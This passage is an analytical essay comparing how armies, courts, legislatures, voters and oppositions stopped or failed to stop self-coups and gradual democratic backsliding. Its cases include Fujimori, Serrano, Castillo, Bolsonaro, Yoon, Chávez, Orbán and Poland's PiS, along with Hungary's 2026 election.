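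Business leaders took different sides in the two countries. In Guatemala they joined unions and political parties in the Instancia Nacional de Consenso, a forum that Cameron credits with pushing a paralysed and discredited Congress to choose a new president. Business opposition was partly a response to foreign pressure, since exporters feared losing US trade preferences. In Peru, Jorge Camet, who had led the main business confederation, joined Fujimori's cabinet within months.

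Foreign pressure does less to explain why one attempt failed and the other succeeded, because Washington suspended aid to both governments. In Peru the pressure led to new elections, but the old Congress stayed closed and Fujimori used the elections to entrench his changes. Outsiders could penalize a self-coup, but in Peru they couldn't reverse one that the army and most of the public supported.

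Popularity is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Peruvians rallied behind Fujimori, and Guatemalans turned against Serrano. Judges, business leaders and officers risk less by resisting an unpopular president, so popularity could explain several of the other differences. It also fits other cases, since Saied was popular in July 2021, while Castillo and Yoon had poor ratings when they acted. Cameron remarks that a surprising number of the self-coups of the 1990s won public support, including in referendums and later presidential elections. Bolsonaro's case fits less well, since he had just won more than 49 percent of the vote, yet two of his three commanders were unwilling to back him.

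Comparing only Peru and Guatemala can't show which of several differences between them mattered, but the order of events in Guatemala helps. The court and the electoral board acted early in the week, the army's leaders wavered for several days, and Serrano left once the army would no longer support him. The army's decision was therefore probably the last step in a process that began with the court and the public. Serrano had copied Fujimori's decrees, but he lacked the standing with officers and voters that had made them work in Peru.

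Afterwards, Peru's party system virtually collapsed, while Guatemala's grew stronger. Of the self-coups Cameron studied, Guatemala's was the only one that failed and the only one that ended with a stronger party system.

### Two refusals in 2022

Thirty years after Fujimori, another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, tried much the same thing and failed. On 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was to debate his removal for the third time, he announced on television that he was dissolving it. He said he would rule by decree, reorganize the courts and hold elections for a new Congress with power to write a constitution. Several of his ministers resigned, and the armed forces and the police issued a joint statement refusing to support unconstitutional acts. Congress removed him with 101 votes, after two earlier attempts had fallen well short of the 87 required. Police arrested him the same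 day.

The officers acted without waiting for a court. Their joint statement cited the rule in Peru's constitution that a president may dissolve Congress only after it has denied confidence to two cabinets, which had not happened. That rule was simple enough for a general to apply without a judge. Castillo also seems to have done little to win officers over, whereas Fujimori had secured the military's backing. Officers may have been more careful because the abuses of Fujimori's regime eventually brought it down and some of his generals went to prison.

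In Brazil, military commanders refused to support a self-coup before any public order was given. President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 run-off to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. The commanders of the army and the air force, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, later told police that Bolsonaro had discussed with them a draft decree that would have let him overturn the result, and that they refused to support it. Baptista Júnior also testified that the navy's commander, Almir Garnier, had put his troops at Bolsonaro's disposal. Bolsonaro never signed the decree. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

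In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one of attempting a coup, among other crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. He denied planning a coup and said he had only discussed options the constitution allowed. The panel also convicted Garnier. The commanders' testimony is open to doubt because they had sat in those meetings and had good reason to stress how firmly they refused. But the two largely supported each other's accounts, and no troops moved.

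The motives of Brazil's generals are less certain than their refusal. Grewal cites reports that US pressure was decisive in persuading them. If so, foreign pressure worked better in Brazil than in Peru in 1992, perhaps because it reached the officers before they had committed themselves. In Tunisia, the United States cut military aid only after Saied's self-coup, and then gradually and by just half. Grewal thinks the cuts were never enough to change the army's calculation.

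Brazil also shows that treating the military as a single veto player can be misleading, because its three service commanders disagreed. The army's refusal mattered most because the army has by far the most soldiers, and a president backed only by the navy would have struggled to hold the capital.

### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, claiming that opposition parties harboured "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. Soldiers landed at the National Assembly by helicopter and tried to reach the chamber. Lawmakers, parliamentary staff and ordinary citizens barricaded the entrances, while other lawmakers forced their way in past soldiers and police. Just after 1 a.m. the members present voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would lift it. *Making Sense of South Korea's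 Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, the source for these times, concludes that the country's democracy "barely survived".

South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly's members demands it. The vote succeeded only because enough members could reach the chamber in time. A court later found that Yoon had also tried to have political opponents arrested, including the leader of his own party.

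Analysts dispute whether the army or the public stopped Yoon. An analysis from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, attributes his failure to the quick and united resistance of the opposition parties and civic groups. It notes that he had loyalists in crucial military commands, and suggests that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. History had made the public readier to resist. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* notes that no president had declared martial law since 1979, and that Koreans remembered it as an autocrat's tool.

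The Constitutional Court's April 2025 judgment removing Yoon from office attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his superior had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he himself had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way there.

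GIGA's explanation and the court's are consistent, because commanders and their units behaved differently. The top generals mostly obeyed Yoon, but the people who would have had to use force against lawmakers and civilians were slower to act. The crowd meant that soldiers would have needed more violence to complete their task, and many of them weren't willing to use that much. The Assembly needed less than three hours to vote, so a delay of a few hours was enough.

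One armed body, the Presidential Security Service, stayed loyal to Yoon for longer. In January 2025, after the Assembly had impeached him, it used barricades to block investigators who came to his residence with an arrest warrant. According to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*, the judges found no valid grounds for the obstruction. Police eventually arrested him, but a fairly small security force had been able to delay the arrest.

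Courts have since punished Yoon and officials who took part in the attempt. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). The presiding judge said that sending armed soldiers to parliament by helicopter was itself an act of insurrection. The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years, and four other former military and police officials received between three and 18. In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon, making it final. He had been convicted of obstructing his arrest, falsifying a martial law proclamation and failing to let his cabinet deliberate (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). Several ministers had testified that he simply told them what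 he had decided.

An appeals court later found that Yoon had sent drones over North Korea in October 2024 to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. In December 2026 it reduced his sentence for this from 30 years to 23, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. Yoon says the drones were a legitimate response to North Korean provocations. The ruling on his appeal against the life sentence is due in January.

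The sentences given to officials who never commanded a soldier may do the most to affect a future attempt, because they show other Korean officials that even routine preparations can lead to prison. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) lists 15 years for the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo. The former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, received 25 years, which an appeals court cut to nine in October 2026. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years over martial law* (2026) reports that the judges held two acts against him. On the night of the martial law declaration, he had the official in charge of travel bans called in to work, and he told the head of the prison service to check how much room it had.

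### Does the army decide?

Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that military backing separates self-coups that succeed from those that fail. Starting from the Cline Center's register, they identified 31 self-coups between 1951 and 2021 and compared nine in countries that were at least minimally democratic. The army supported the leader in all three that succeeded (Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru). The leader had no military support in five of the six that failed (Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador, Gambia, El Salvador and the United States).

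In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police and gave lawmakers a week to approve a security loan, threatening a popular uprising if they refused. The soldiers obeyed him, but the Supreme Court ruled a few days later that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat.

The pattern is strong, but it rests on only nine cases. Pion-Berlin and colleagues chose them from 31 self-coups, and Goldsmith's dataset has almost five times that many. The coding also records each army's final position, which can hide what led the army to take it. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to retire the entire high court. Congress voted to depose him a few weeks later, and the military withdrew its support only when he refused to leave. In Gambia in 2017, it took a military operation by neighbouring West African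 states to force out Yahya Jammeh, who had rejected his election defeat, so his own army's refusal can't be the whole explanation.

South Korea would be hard to classify under this scheme. Yoon's attempt is a second case that failed despite military support if his loyal generals represent the army, but it confirms the rule if the hesitant units do. Because people can interpret a divided army either way afterward, the claim that "the army decides" is harder to refute than it looks.

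Closing a parliament also takes few soldiers, so most of an army needn't take part. Bukele interrupted El Salvador's legislature with 50 soldiers and police. The rest of the army can help a self-coup by staying in barracks. Refusal matters most when it comes from the units sent to the parliament, as in Seoul, or from a commander who speaks for the whole force, as in Lima in 2022.

Grewal concludes that powerful armies used to politics are more likely to stage coups of their own, while weaker, less political ones are more likely to help a president carry out a self-coup. An apolitical army has more to gain from a president's favours, and its officers may see refusing an order as a breach of their duty to civilians. Tunisia fits this pattern well, as do the refusals in Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil, whose armies all had long political histories.

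Peru in 1992 doesn't fit the pattern, because a highly political army backed Fujimori. Grewal's argument about self-interest can explain this, since officers fighting a dirty war valued impunity highly, but his argument about professional deference can't. Peru's army then refused to back Castillo in 2022. An army's type therefore creates a tendency at most, and what the president offers and how long he seems likely to last can outweigh it.

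If Grewal is right, the norm that officers obey civilian leaders, which helps protect a democracy from military coups, can also make it easier for a president to carry out a self-coup. The norm gives an officer no guidance when the civilian he has learned to obey gives an illegal order. It is still worth having, because military coups caused more than 61 percent of democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, according to Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization*.

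### Whether courts and legislatures can do it alone

Courts and legislatures have no soldiers, and several presidents have ignored them. In September 1993, Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament and suspended its highest court. Parliament refused to disband, and in October the army shelled the parliament building and detained the leaders of the resistance. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko defied the constitutional court for two years. When legislators tried to impeach him in 1996, he won a referendum that greatly expanded his powers. Cameron describes both cases. The Russian parliament had some armed supporters, but the army did not side with the judges or legislators in either country.

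El Salvador in 2020 is the closest case to a court stopping a president on its own. Bukele backed down after a ruling, although soldiers had obeyed him. But he had wanted a loan, had not closed the legislature, and risked little by backing down. A president who has already dissolved parliament has much more to lose by retreating, so the case is weak evidence about whether a ruling would stop a full self-coup.

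In the other cases, legal institutions seem to have worked mainly through the people who had to carry out the orders. A ruling or a vote established that the order was illegal, so officers did not have to judge a constitutional question themselves. It also protected those who refused, because disobeying a president is a grave offence for a soldier unless the order is unlawful. An officer who considers refusing alone has to guess what others will do, but after a public ruling he knows that the other officers have heard it too. Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers side with whoever they expect others to accept, suggests that the effect of this shared knowledge could be large.

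Guatemala shows all three, since the court ruled, ordered ministers to enforce the ruling, and did so while the army was still undecided. In Seoul the Assembly's vote had a similar effect, and troops began to leave the building soon after it. In Tunisia, by contrast, the general who worried about entering politics had no constitutional court to consult, and the parliament that might have voted was locked. A clear constitutional text can sometimes replace a court ruling, as it did for the Peruvian officers in 2022.

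By the same reasoning, Grewal's main proposal is to give defence ministries independent legal offices, and to give armies and parliaments channels for referring doubtful orders to judges. He quotes an open letter by 13 former US defence secretaries and chairmen of the joint chiefs, who wrote that judges also exercise civilian control when they review military orders. An army that asks a court before it acts is therefore still under civilian control. Referrals would have to be fast, however. Yoon's attempt was over in six hours, so a referral that took a week would have come too late.

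Some scholars of civil-military relations argue that the military should never refuse orders from elected civilians, who have a "right to be wrong" and should be corrected by voters. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reply that this fails when the order is meant to stop voters from correcting them, and that officers may dissent from orders that are illegal or undermine democratic safeguards. The objection still has some force, because an army that refuses a president's orders can easily go further and help remove him. Ecuador's soldiers escorted Gutiérrez out of the palace, and the Honduran officers who flew Zelaya to Costa Rica in 2009 also said they were enforcing a court's order.

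### The attempts nobody made

All of this evidence comes from leaders who attempted a self-coup. A president who expects his army to refuse will usually not give the order, so the evidence misses the cases in which a check works best. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters of ordinary coups also weigh their chances first, so researchers must model the decision to try together with the outcome.

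The record of attempted self-coups can badly understate how often armies restrain presidents. Suppose 100 presidents would like to close their legislatures. Eighty know that their army would refuse, so they do nothing. The other 20 expect the army to obey, and 12 of them are right. Historians would find 20 attempts with a 60 percent success rate, and would rightly conclude that army support decides whether attempts succeed. But armies would have stopped 88 of the 100 presidents, including the 80 who never tried.

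The United States in 2020 may be a real case of this kind. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, regretted walking with Trump through Lafayette Square in June, after security forces had cleared protesters from it. He apologized in public without asking the White House. When Trump threatened to use the military against unrest at home, generals warned him of the political consequences. About a week after the November election, Milley said in a speech that soldiers take no oath to "a tyrant or a dictator". Trump never directly ordered the army to keep him in office. In their view, the closest he came was telling his acting defence secretary to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators coming to Washington on 6 January. Nobody can prove that Milley's signals stopped Trump from giving such an order, since he might never have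 given one anyway.

Bolsonaro's meetings with his commanders fall between an attempted self-coup and a plan dropped in secret. The public learned of them only because Lula took office and the police investigated. If a president sounded out his generals, was refused and then served out his term, the episode probably wouldn't appear in any dataset.

A second distortion works in the opposite direction. Gretchen Helmke, whose work Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, argues that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and a deal with the legislature looks impossible. Let *p* be a leader's estimate of the chance of success, *G* what he gains if he succeeds and *L* what he loses if he fails, both compared with doing nothing. Trying is worthwhile when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. If the gain and the loss are equal, he needs better than even odds. If he expects to lose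 office or go to prison anyway, failure leaves him little worse off than doing nothing. If *L* is only a tenth of *G*, a chance of about 9 percent is enough.

Many of the failed attempts came from leaders who were already in danger of losing office. Serrano was under investigation and feared impeachment, Castillo faced a removal vote on the afternoon of his attempt, and in Indonesia in 2001 Abdurrahman Wahid was already facing impeachment proceedings. Jammeh and Bolsonaro had just lost elections. Some of these leaders probably acted from a weak position because they had little left to lose, so their defeats are weaker evidence of what the same courts and armies would do against a stronger president. Fujimori and Saied, who succeeded, were not about to lose office and could choose when to act.

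## Who stopped the gradual dismantling of checks

Fujimori and Saied gave orders that soldiers could have refused. A leader who removes checks one at a time rarely has to give such an order. A new law lowers the retirement age for judges or changes who appoints the electoral commission, and civil servants carry it out like any other. Armies have therefore played little part in stopping executive aggrandizement. Voters, opposition parties and members of the leader's own party have sometimes stopped it, usually after years of damage.

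### Why few people resist in time

Cleary and Öztürk (2022), in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, attribute much of the opposition's difficulty to uncertainty. When a president uses a decree to bypass parliament on a single issue, opposition parties must guess whether this is the first step towards sidelining parliament altogether. If it is and they let it pass, they may never have as good a chance to stop him again. Fighting a decree that was only a one-off wastes money and goodwill and may provoke the president into going further. Leaders tend to keep the powers they gain, so the opposition is strongest early on, when the threat is least clear.

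The leader can also say truthfully that an elected parliament approved each step. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues call this route legislative capture in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*. It is the most common route in the 15 country studies that their article introduces in the *Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*. A disciplined party passes the laws while opposition members still sit in the chamber, which makes it hard to convince people that democracy is in danger. Some changes concern party bylaws or parliamentary procedure, and others arrive in long bills that mix harmful clauses with popular ones. Leaders without such a party can bypass the legislature with a referendum, which Riedl and colleagues call plebiscitary override, or take power by decree. In a fourth route, elite collusion, rival oligarchs share power and no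 single leader need dominate.

The people best placed to object are often early targets. In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell (2024) studied nine episodes of aggrandizement and found that leaders tended to attack the media and civic groups first. The leaders weakened the courts in every case except South Korea, but suspended the legislature only in Ecuador and Turkey. Most of them had a friendly majority in the legislature and so had little reason to attack it.

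### Venezuela under Chávez and Maduro

Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 without a majority in Congress. The following year voters approved an assembly to write a new constitution, and his supporters won more than 90% of its seats. The assembly stripped Congress of most of its powers and began dismissing judges. Voters then approved a constitution that abolished the Senate and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six. Chávez had campaigned on constitutional reform, and the new constitution kept a limit on terms and let voters recall the president. He could therefore plausibly call it more democratic than the old one.

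The opposition at first relied only on elections, and lost the presidential election of 2000. After Chávez issued a package of decree-laws in 2001, much of the opposition turned to other methods, and with each attempt it lost a check on his power.

- In April 2002 officers removed Chávez for two days. Loyal troops brought him back, and he could then purge the army of his opponents.
- In the winter of 2002–03 a strike at the state oil company tried to force him out. The government dismissed about 18,000 employees and took direct control of the country's main source of revenue.
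- In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election, and his allies took every seat.

Chávez's side also removed checks by law. In 2004 his narrow majority in the legislature enlarged the high court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new places with sympathizers. In 2007 the government declined to renew the broadcasting licence of RCTV, a popular opposition channel, and in 2009 a referendum abolished the term limit. Kaufman reports that V-Dem's score for the high court's independence, which runs from 0 to about 4, fell from 2.33 before Chávez took office to 0.13 in 2013, the year he died.

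Nicolás Maduro, his successor, was less popular but inherited that court. In December 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. Before the new members took office, the outgoing majority appointed 13 more high court judges. The court suspended several opposition deputies, which ended the two-thirds majority, and later annulled the legislature's acts. In 2016 the authorities halted a petition for a recall vote, and in 2017 a new constituent assembly, whose election the opposition boycotted, took over lawmaking. After the July 2024 presidential election, the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, although the opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed he had lost heavily. Voters had rejected the government twice, but it controlled the bodies that should have enforced the results.

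### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election with a little over half of the votes and 68 percent of the seats. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members can change the constitution, so Fidesz could pass any law or amendment without opposition votes. Williamson and colleagues describe the main steps that followed.

| Years | What Fidesz did | Check it weakened |
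|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Lowered the majority needed to prepare a new constitution, then passed one without any other party's support | The opposition's say over the constitution |
| 2011 | Made media outlets register with a new authority that could fine them or shut them down | Press and broadcasters |
| 2011–12 | Enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 | Review of new laws |
| 2012 | Cut the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, forcing out 274 | Ordinary courts |
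| 2011–14 | Abolished 187 parliamentary seats, redrew constituencies, and filled the Electoral Commission with loyalists | Voters |
| 2013 | Amended the constitution to curb the courts after they resisted | What remained of judicial review |

The European Court of Justice ruled against the lower retirement age, but by then other people held the judges' posts. The government paid the judges compensation and offered them different positions. Fidesz also made its changes harder for later governments to undo by writing rules on many subjects into "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. In 2018 people close to Orbán gathered hundreds of media outlets into one foundation, KESMA. In the dataset that Williamson and colleagues use, Hungary's democracy broke down that year, although some researchers disputed the classification.

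### Poland's narrower majority

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) began much as Fidesz had, but it won only 51 percent of the seats in the lower house in 2015, enough to pass ordinary laws but not to amend the constitution. PiS filled the Constitutional Tribunal through disputed appointments and gave parliament the power to choose the judges who sit on the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates new judges. Poland's score for judicial independence fell from 3.65 to 0.99, almost as low as Hungary's 0.87.

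In October 2023 a coalition led by Donald Tusk won a majority, and PiS gave up power. Kaufman attributes the difference from Hungary mainly to the size of the PiS majority. PiS could not rebuild the constitutional system as Orbán had, and it had also lost control of the Senate. The courts can hardly explain the difference, since they had lost nearly as much independence as Hungary's.

Repair in Poland has been slow, partly because of the checks that survived. When more people can block changes, a democracy is harder to dismantle but also harder to restore. PiS appointees in the Constitutional Tribunal and the judicial council blocked attempts to restore civil liberties and enforce European rulings. PiS still held more than two-fifths of the lower house, enough to stop any constitutional amendment. In 2025 Karol Nawrocki, the candidate it backed, won the presidency by 51 percent to 49, which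 gave him a veto over new laws.

Poland scored 0.82 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in 2014, 0.44 in 2023 and 0.62 in 2024. Of the dozen or so countries that Kaufman follows after a backsliding leader left office, only four had regained or passed their earlier level by 2024.

### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungarian voters removed Orbán on 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, led a new party, Tisza, to 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz won 52 and the far-right party Our Homeland won six. Turnout was about 79 percent. *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (Bluewin, 2026) reports that Orbán conceded before the count had finished and congratulated Magyar by telephone.

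Fidesz lost even though it directly or indirectly influenced about 80 percent of the media market, according to an estimate by two press freedom organizations cited by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 in *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky* (2026). In *Breaking the Spell* (2026), the advocacy group D-Hub credits Magyar's win to his visits to more than 700 towns and villages, some 2,500 local groups of supporters, and a campaign about living standards that also appealed to disappointed Fidesz voters. D-Hub is sympathetic to Magyar and did not measure each factor's contribution.

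The electoral system Fidesz had built magnified the lead of whichever party came first, so it helped Magyar as it had once helped Orbán. By D-Hub's figures, Fidesz turned 54 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats in 2022, and Tisza turned 55 percent into 71 percent four years later. Under proportional rules, Magyar would have had a majority but no power to change the constitution, and his position would have been more like Tusk's.

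He used that power quickly. In his victory speech he called on the president, the heads of the judicial bodies and the chief prosecutor to resign, and threatened to remove the judicial heads and the prosecutor if they refused (Magyar Nemzet, *Tisza Party Secures Two-Thirds Majority, Fidesz–KDNP to Continue in Opposition*, 2026). In July parliament passed a constitutional amendment that ended the terms of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected, and of four constitutional judges. Sulyok approved the amendment and left office, saying he had no choice (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

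His successor was András Baka, a former president of the Supreme Court whose term Fidesz had cut short in 2012, also by constitutional change. In September parliament elected five Tisza nominees to the Constitutional Court. HírTV's *Egyhangúlag megválasztották az öt tiszás alkotmánybírót* (2026) describes the vote as unanimous, but Fidesz had refused to take part.

ČT24 reports that Amnesty International welcomed the parts of the amendment that gave judges more influence over who leads the judiciary and restored the Constitutional Court's power to review some budget laws. But the government had skipped the legally required public consultation and left five days for debate, and Amnesty thought that cutting terms short cast doubt on the independence of the affected institutions. Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, found the government too confrontational, though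 he noted that Magyar had sometimes admitted mistakes and withdrawn bad nominations.

Fidesz's supporters make a harsher case. Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) objects to two new limits on time in office. One bars anybody who has served eight years as prime minister since 1990, currently only Orbán. The other caps service in parliament at 12 years, and from 2030 it would exclude about half of the Fidesz and Our Homeland members but nobody in Tisza's group. The newspaper is partisan, but its objection is reasonable, because Fidesz itself often used rules that applied to everyone on paper but mainly to opponents in practice. In May, Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission, a European panel of constitutional lawyers, for an opinion. The newspaper expected it in December, almost five months after he left office.

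Tisza has also given up some control. Its media law gives opposition nominees and representatives of professional bodies seats on the council that supervises public broadcasting, although a monitoring report found that Magyar had intervened in two appointments. On 2 December he announced a bill on how to write a new constitution, and he has promised a constitution and a new electoral law by 2030 (Sputnik, *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution*, 2026). The electoral law will be the better test of his intentions, because Tisza would probably lose its two-thirds majority under fairer rules. Orbán remained in politics, and Fidesz re-elected him as leader in June (Jutarnji list, *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu*, 2026).

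### Legislative majorities and polarization

In their 2021 book *Backsliding*, Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied 16 countries whose liberal democracy scores had fallen significantly between the 1970s and 2019. They argue that polarization and party realignment bring would-be autocrats to power, and that these leaders then use parliamentary majorities to dismantle democracy. The ruling party and its allies controlled the legislature in every country except Brazil and the United States during Trump's first term.

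Because the book covers only countries that declined, it cannot show whether legislative majorities made the difference. Kaufman's later paper adds a comparison group of 13 countries where leaders with doubtful commitments to democracy took office but did little lasting damage to it. The ruling party held a majority at some point in 20 of the 22 backsliding countries, while only three ruling parties in the comparison group won at least half of the seats. The groups differed much less in polarization. Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia, which he classifies as having avoided backsliding, were almost as polarized as Hungary and Poland. Once a leader like this holds office, a majority therefore seems to matter more than a polarized public.

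The comparison has two weaknesses. Kaufman records each party's highest share of seats, and that share can be a result of backsliding as well as a cause. Venezuela's figure is 100 percent because the opposition boycotted the election. He also counts only one party's seats, though the leader may have had allies. He gives President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia about 40 percent and credits Congress with frustrating him. But Congress approved a referendum on letting Uribe run for a third term, and the Constitutional Court stopped it.

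Legislative majorities also explain how backsliding starts better than how it ends. Ruling parties' seat shares peaked at an average of 66 percent where democracy collapsed and 57 percent where it survived, but without Brazil the gap shrinks to four points. Judicial independence differed more clearly, with final scores averaging about 0.8 where democracy collapsed and 1.8 where it survived, but democracy survived in Poland, Ecuador and South Korea with scores below 1.

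### Opposition tactics

Laura Gamboa looks instead at what the opposition did, comparing Venezuela under Chávez with Colombia under Uribe. As Cleary and Öztürk summarize her work, she distinguishes the opposition's goals from its methods. Moderate goals aim to block the president's project, while radical ones aim to end the presidency early. Institutional methods include lawsuits and elections, while extra-institutional ones include coups, violence and boycotts. She considers it dangerous to combine radical goals with extra-institutional methods, because the opposition loses its legitimacy and its positions in the state, and the president gains an excuse to go further. Venezuela's opposition used this combination, which Colombia's mostly avoided.

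Cleary and Öztürk focus on whether the opposition tries to limit the leader's power or to remove the leader by means other than an election. They compare Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela. In all five countries, the opposition was mostly moderate during the leader's first term, partly because it expected to win the next election. After losing, the oppositions chose different strategies.

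- In Venezuela it turned to a coup, a strike and a boycott, and Chávez established an authoritarian regime.
- In Turkey prosecutors tried to have Erdoğan's party banned in 2008, officers attempted a coup in 2016, and he too consolidated power.
- In Thailand protests against Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra ended in a military coup in 2006.
- In Bolivia it stayed moderate through most of Evo Morales's presidency, but he overturned the term limit, and a crisis over the 2019 election forced him out.
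- In Ecuador it stayed moderate throughout, and Correa left office at the end of his term.

Only one of these democracies survived, so the evidence for moderation rests heavily on Ecuador. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an opposition is more likely to take desperate measures against a leader who is winning easily and attacking it hard, and such a leader is more dangerous whatever the opposition does. Cleary and Öztürk reply that Correa and Morales also kept extending their power for years without provoking a radical response. Venezuela is the best evidence, because the steps from the boycott to a legislature without opposition are easy to follow and hardly depend on comparison with other countries.

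South Korea does not fit well on their single scale. In 2016 legislators, including some from her own party, voted to impeach President Park Geun-hye over corruption, and the Constitutional Court removed her the next year. She was removed without an election, yet democracy survived. Gamboa's scheme fits the case better, since the goal of removing her was radical but the methods were constitutional.

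### Leaders' own mistakes

Williamson and colleagues explain survival mainly by the errors of the leaders. They started from a V-Dem dataset of episodes in which a country's electoral democracy score fell by at least 0.1, and left out short episodes and those that began with a coup or self-coup. After excluding two more that did not fit the definition of aggrandizement, they had five survivors. They paired each with the most similar case of breakdown, using the formula

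distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Here *x* is the year the episode began, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *y* is the democracy score at the start. Because the data cover more than a century, a one-year difference in start date counts about as much as a difference of 0.008 in the score.

| Democracy survived | Closest case of breakdown |
|---|---|
| India, 1971–75 | Sri Lanka, 1970–83 |
| Bulgaria, 2001–18 | India, 2000–17 |
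| Ecuador, 2007–13 | Turkey, 2005–13 |
| South Korea, 2008–14 | Hungary, 2006–18 |
| Slovenia, 2011–21 | Hungary, 2006–18 |

In all five democracies that survived, they found, the media exposed the leader's corruption or economic mismanagement, and protests followed. The leader then overestimated his or her popularity and underestimated the remaining checks. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ruled under a state of emergency from 1975, then called an election in 1977 and lost it. Correa responded to protests by promising not to run again in 2017 and backed his former vice president, Lenín Moreno, who won and turned against him. In most of the cases where democracy broke down, leaders avoided such crises or blamed them on minorities and foreigners.

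Explaining leaders' falls by their mistakes is unreliable because scholars usually identify the mistakes after the leaders have fallen. Erdoğan also faced mass protests, over Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, and crushed them with lethal force. If he had lost power as a result, that decision would now look like his great mistake. The pairs also match on only two characteristics. Orbán had two-thirds of the seats, while South Korea's presidents had slim majorities and Slovenia's Janez Janša never had a majority, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of making fewer mistakes from the effect of holding more seats. Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and say other researchers might read the same cases differently.

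### Veto players, strategy or luck?

Ecuador and Turkey are the most useful pair for comparing the explanations, because the ruling party in each had a large majority. But every explanation fits Ecuador. Kaufman points to the split in Correa's party, Cleary and Öztürk to a patient opposition, and Williamson and colleagues to his poor choice of successor. All three things happened, so this one case cannot show which was necessary.

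The split shows that a large majority helps a leader only while its members obey. In the Dominican Republic the ruling party held more than 60 percent of the seats, yet rivals inside it joined the opposition to defeat President Danilo Medina's attempt to run again. Park lost office because members of her party deserted her. Moreno and Magyar also came from the leader's own side. Members of the ruling party are thus veto players, since the leader needs their votes for every legal step.

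Luck cannot be the whole explanation either. Mistakes largely determine when a leader becomes vulnerable, but whether anyone can punish the leader depends on the checks that remain. In February 2024 Hungary's president, Katalin Novák, resigned after the public learned that she had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. The scandal led Magyar to leave Fidesz and oppose it. If he had had no election to contest, the scandal might have had little effect, like Maduro's failures after 2015.

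The opposition's strategy affects which checks remain. Hungary's opposition kept contesting elections for 16 years. This preserved the one way voters could remove Orbán, though it did not prevent the capture of the courts or the media and would have looked like a failure in 2018. Riedl and colleagues had identified local and European elections as places where opposition could survive, and Tisza's strong showing in the 2024 European election was an early example.

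On this evidence, the size and discipline of the ruling party best explain how far a leader gets in dismantling checks. The opposition's restraint and the leader's mistakes help explain whether voters can still reverse the damage. None of these studies has enough cases to measure each factor's separate effect. Poland and Hungary suggest that democracy can survive a captured court as long as the ruling party can still lose elections.

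Voting a ruler out also depends on him leaving office after he loses. Orbán conceded within hours, whereas Maduro claimed victory and kept the presidency. Kaufman notes that rulers in Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela had all gained greater control over the police and the army. Because Orbán conceded, Hungary's police and army never had to choose whose orders to follow.

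## Who stopped leaders from staying past their term

Hungary had no limit on a prime minister's time in office while Orbán governed, so he had no set date for leaving. Most presidents have such a date, and one who wants to stay past it has to do something visible beforehand. Researchers can therefore list the presidents who reached a term limit, see which of them tried to evade it, and ask who stopped those who failed.

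### Sixty attempts

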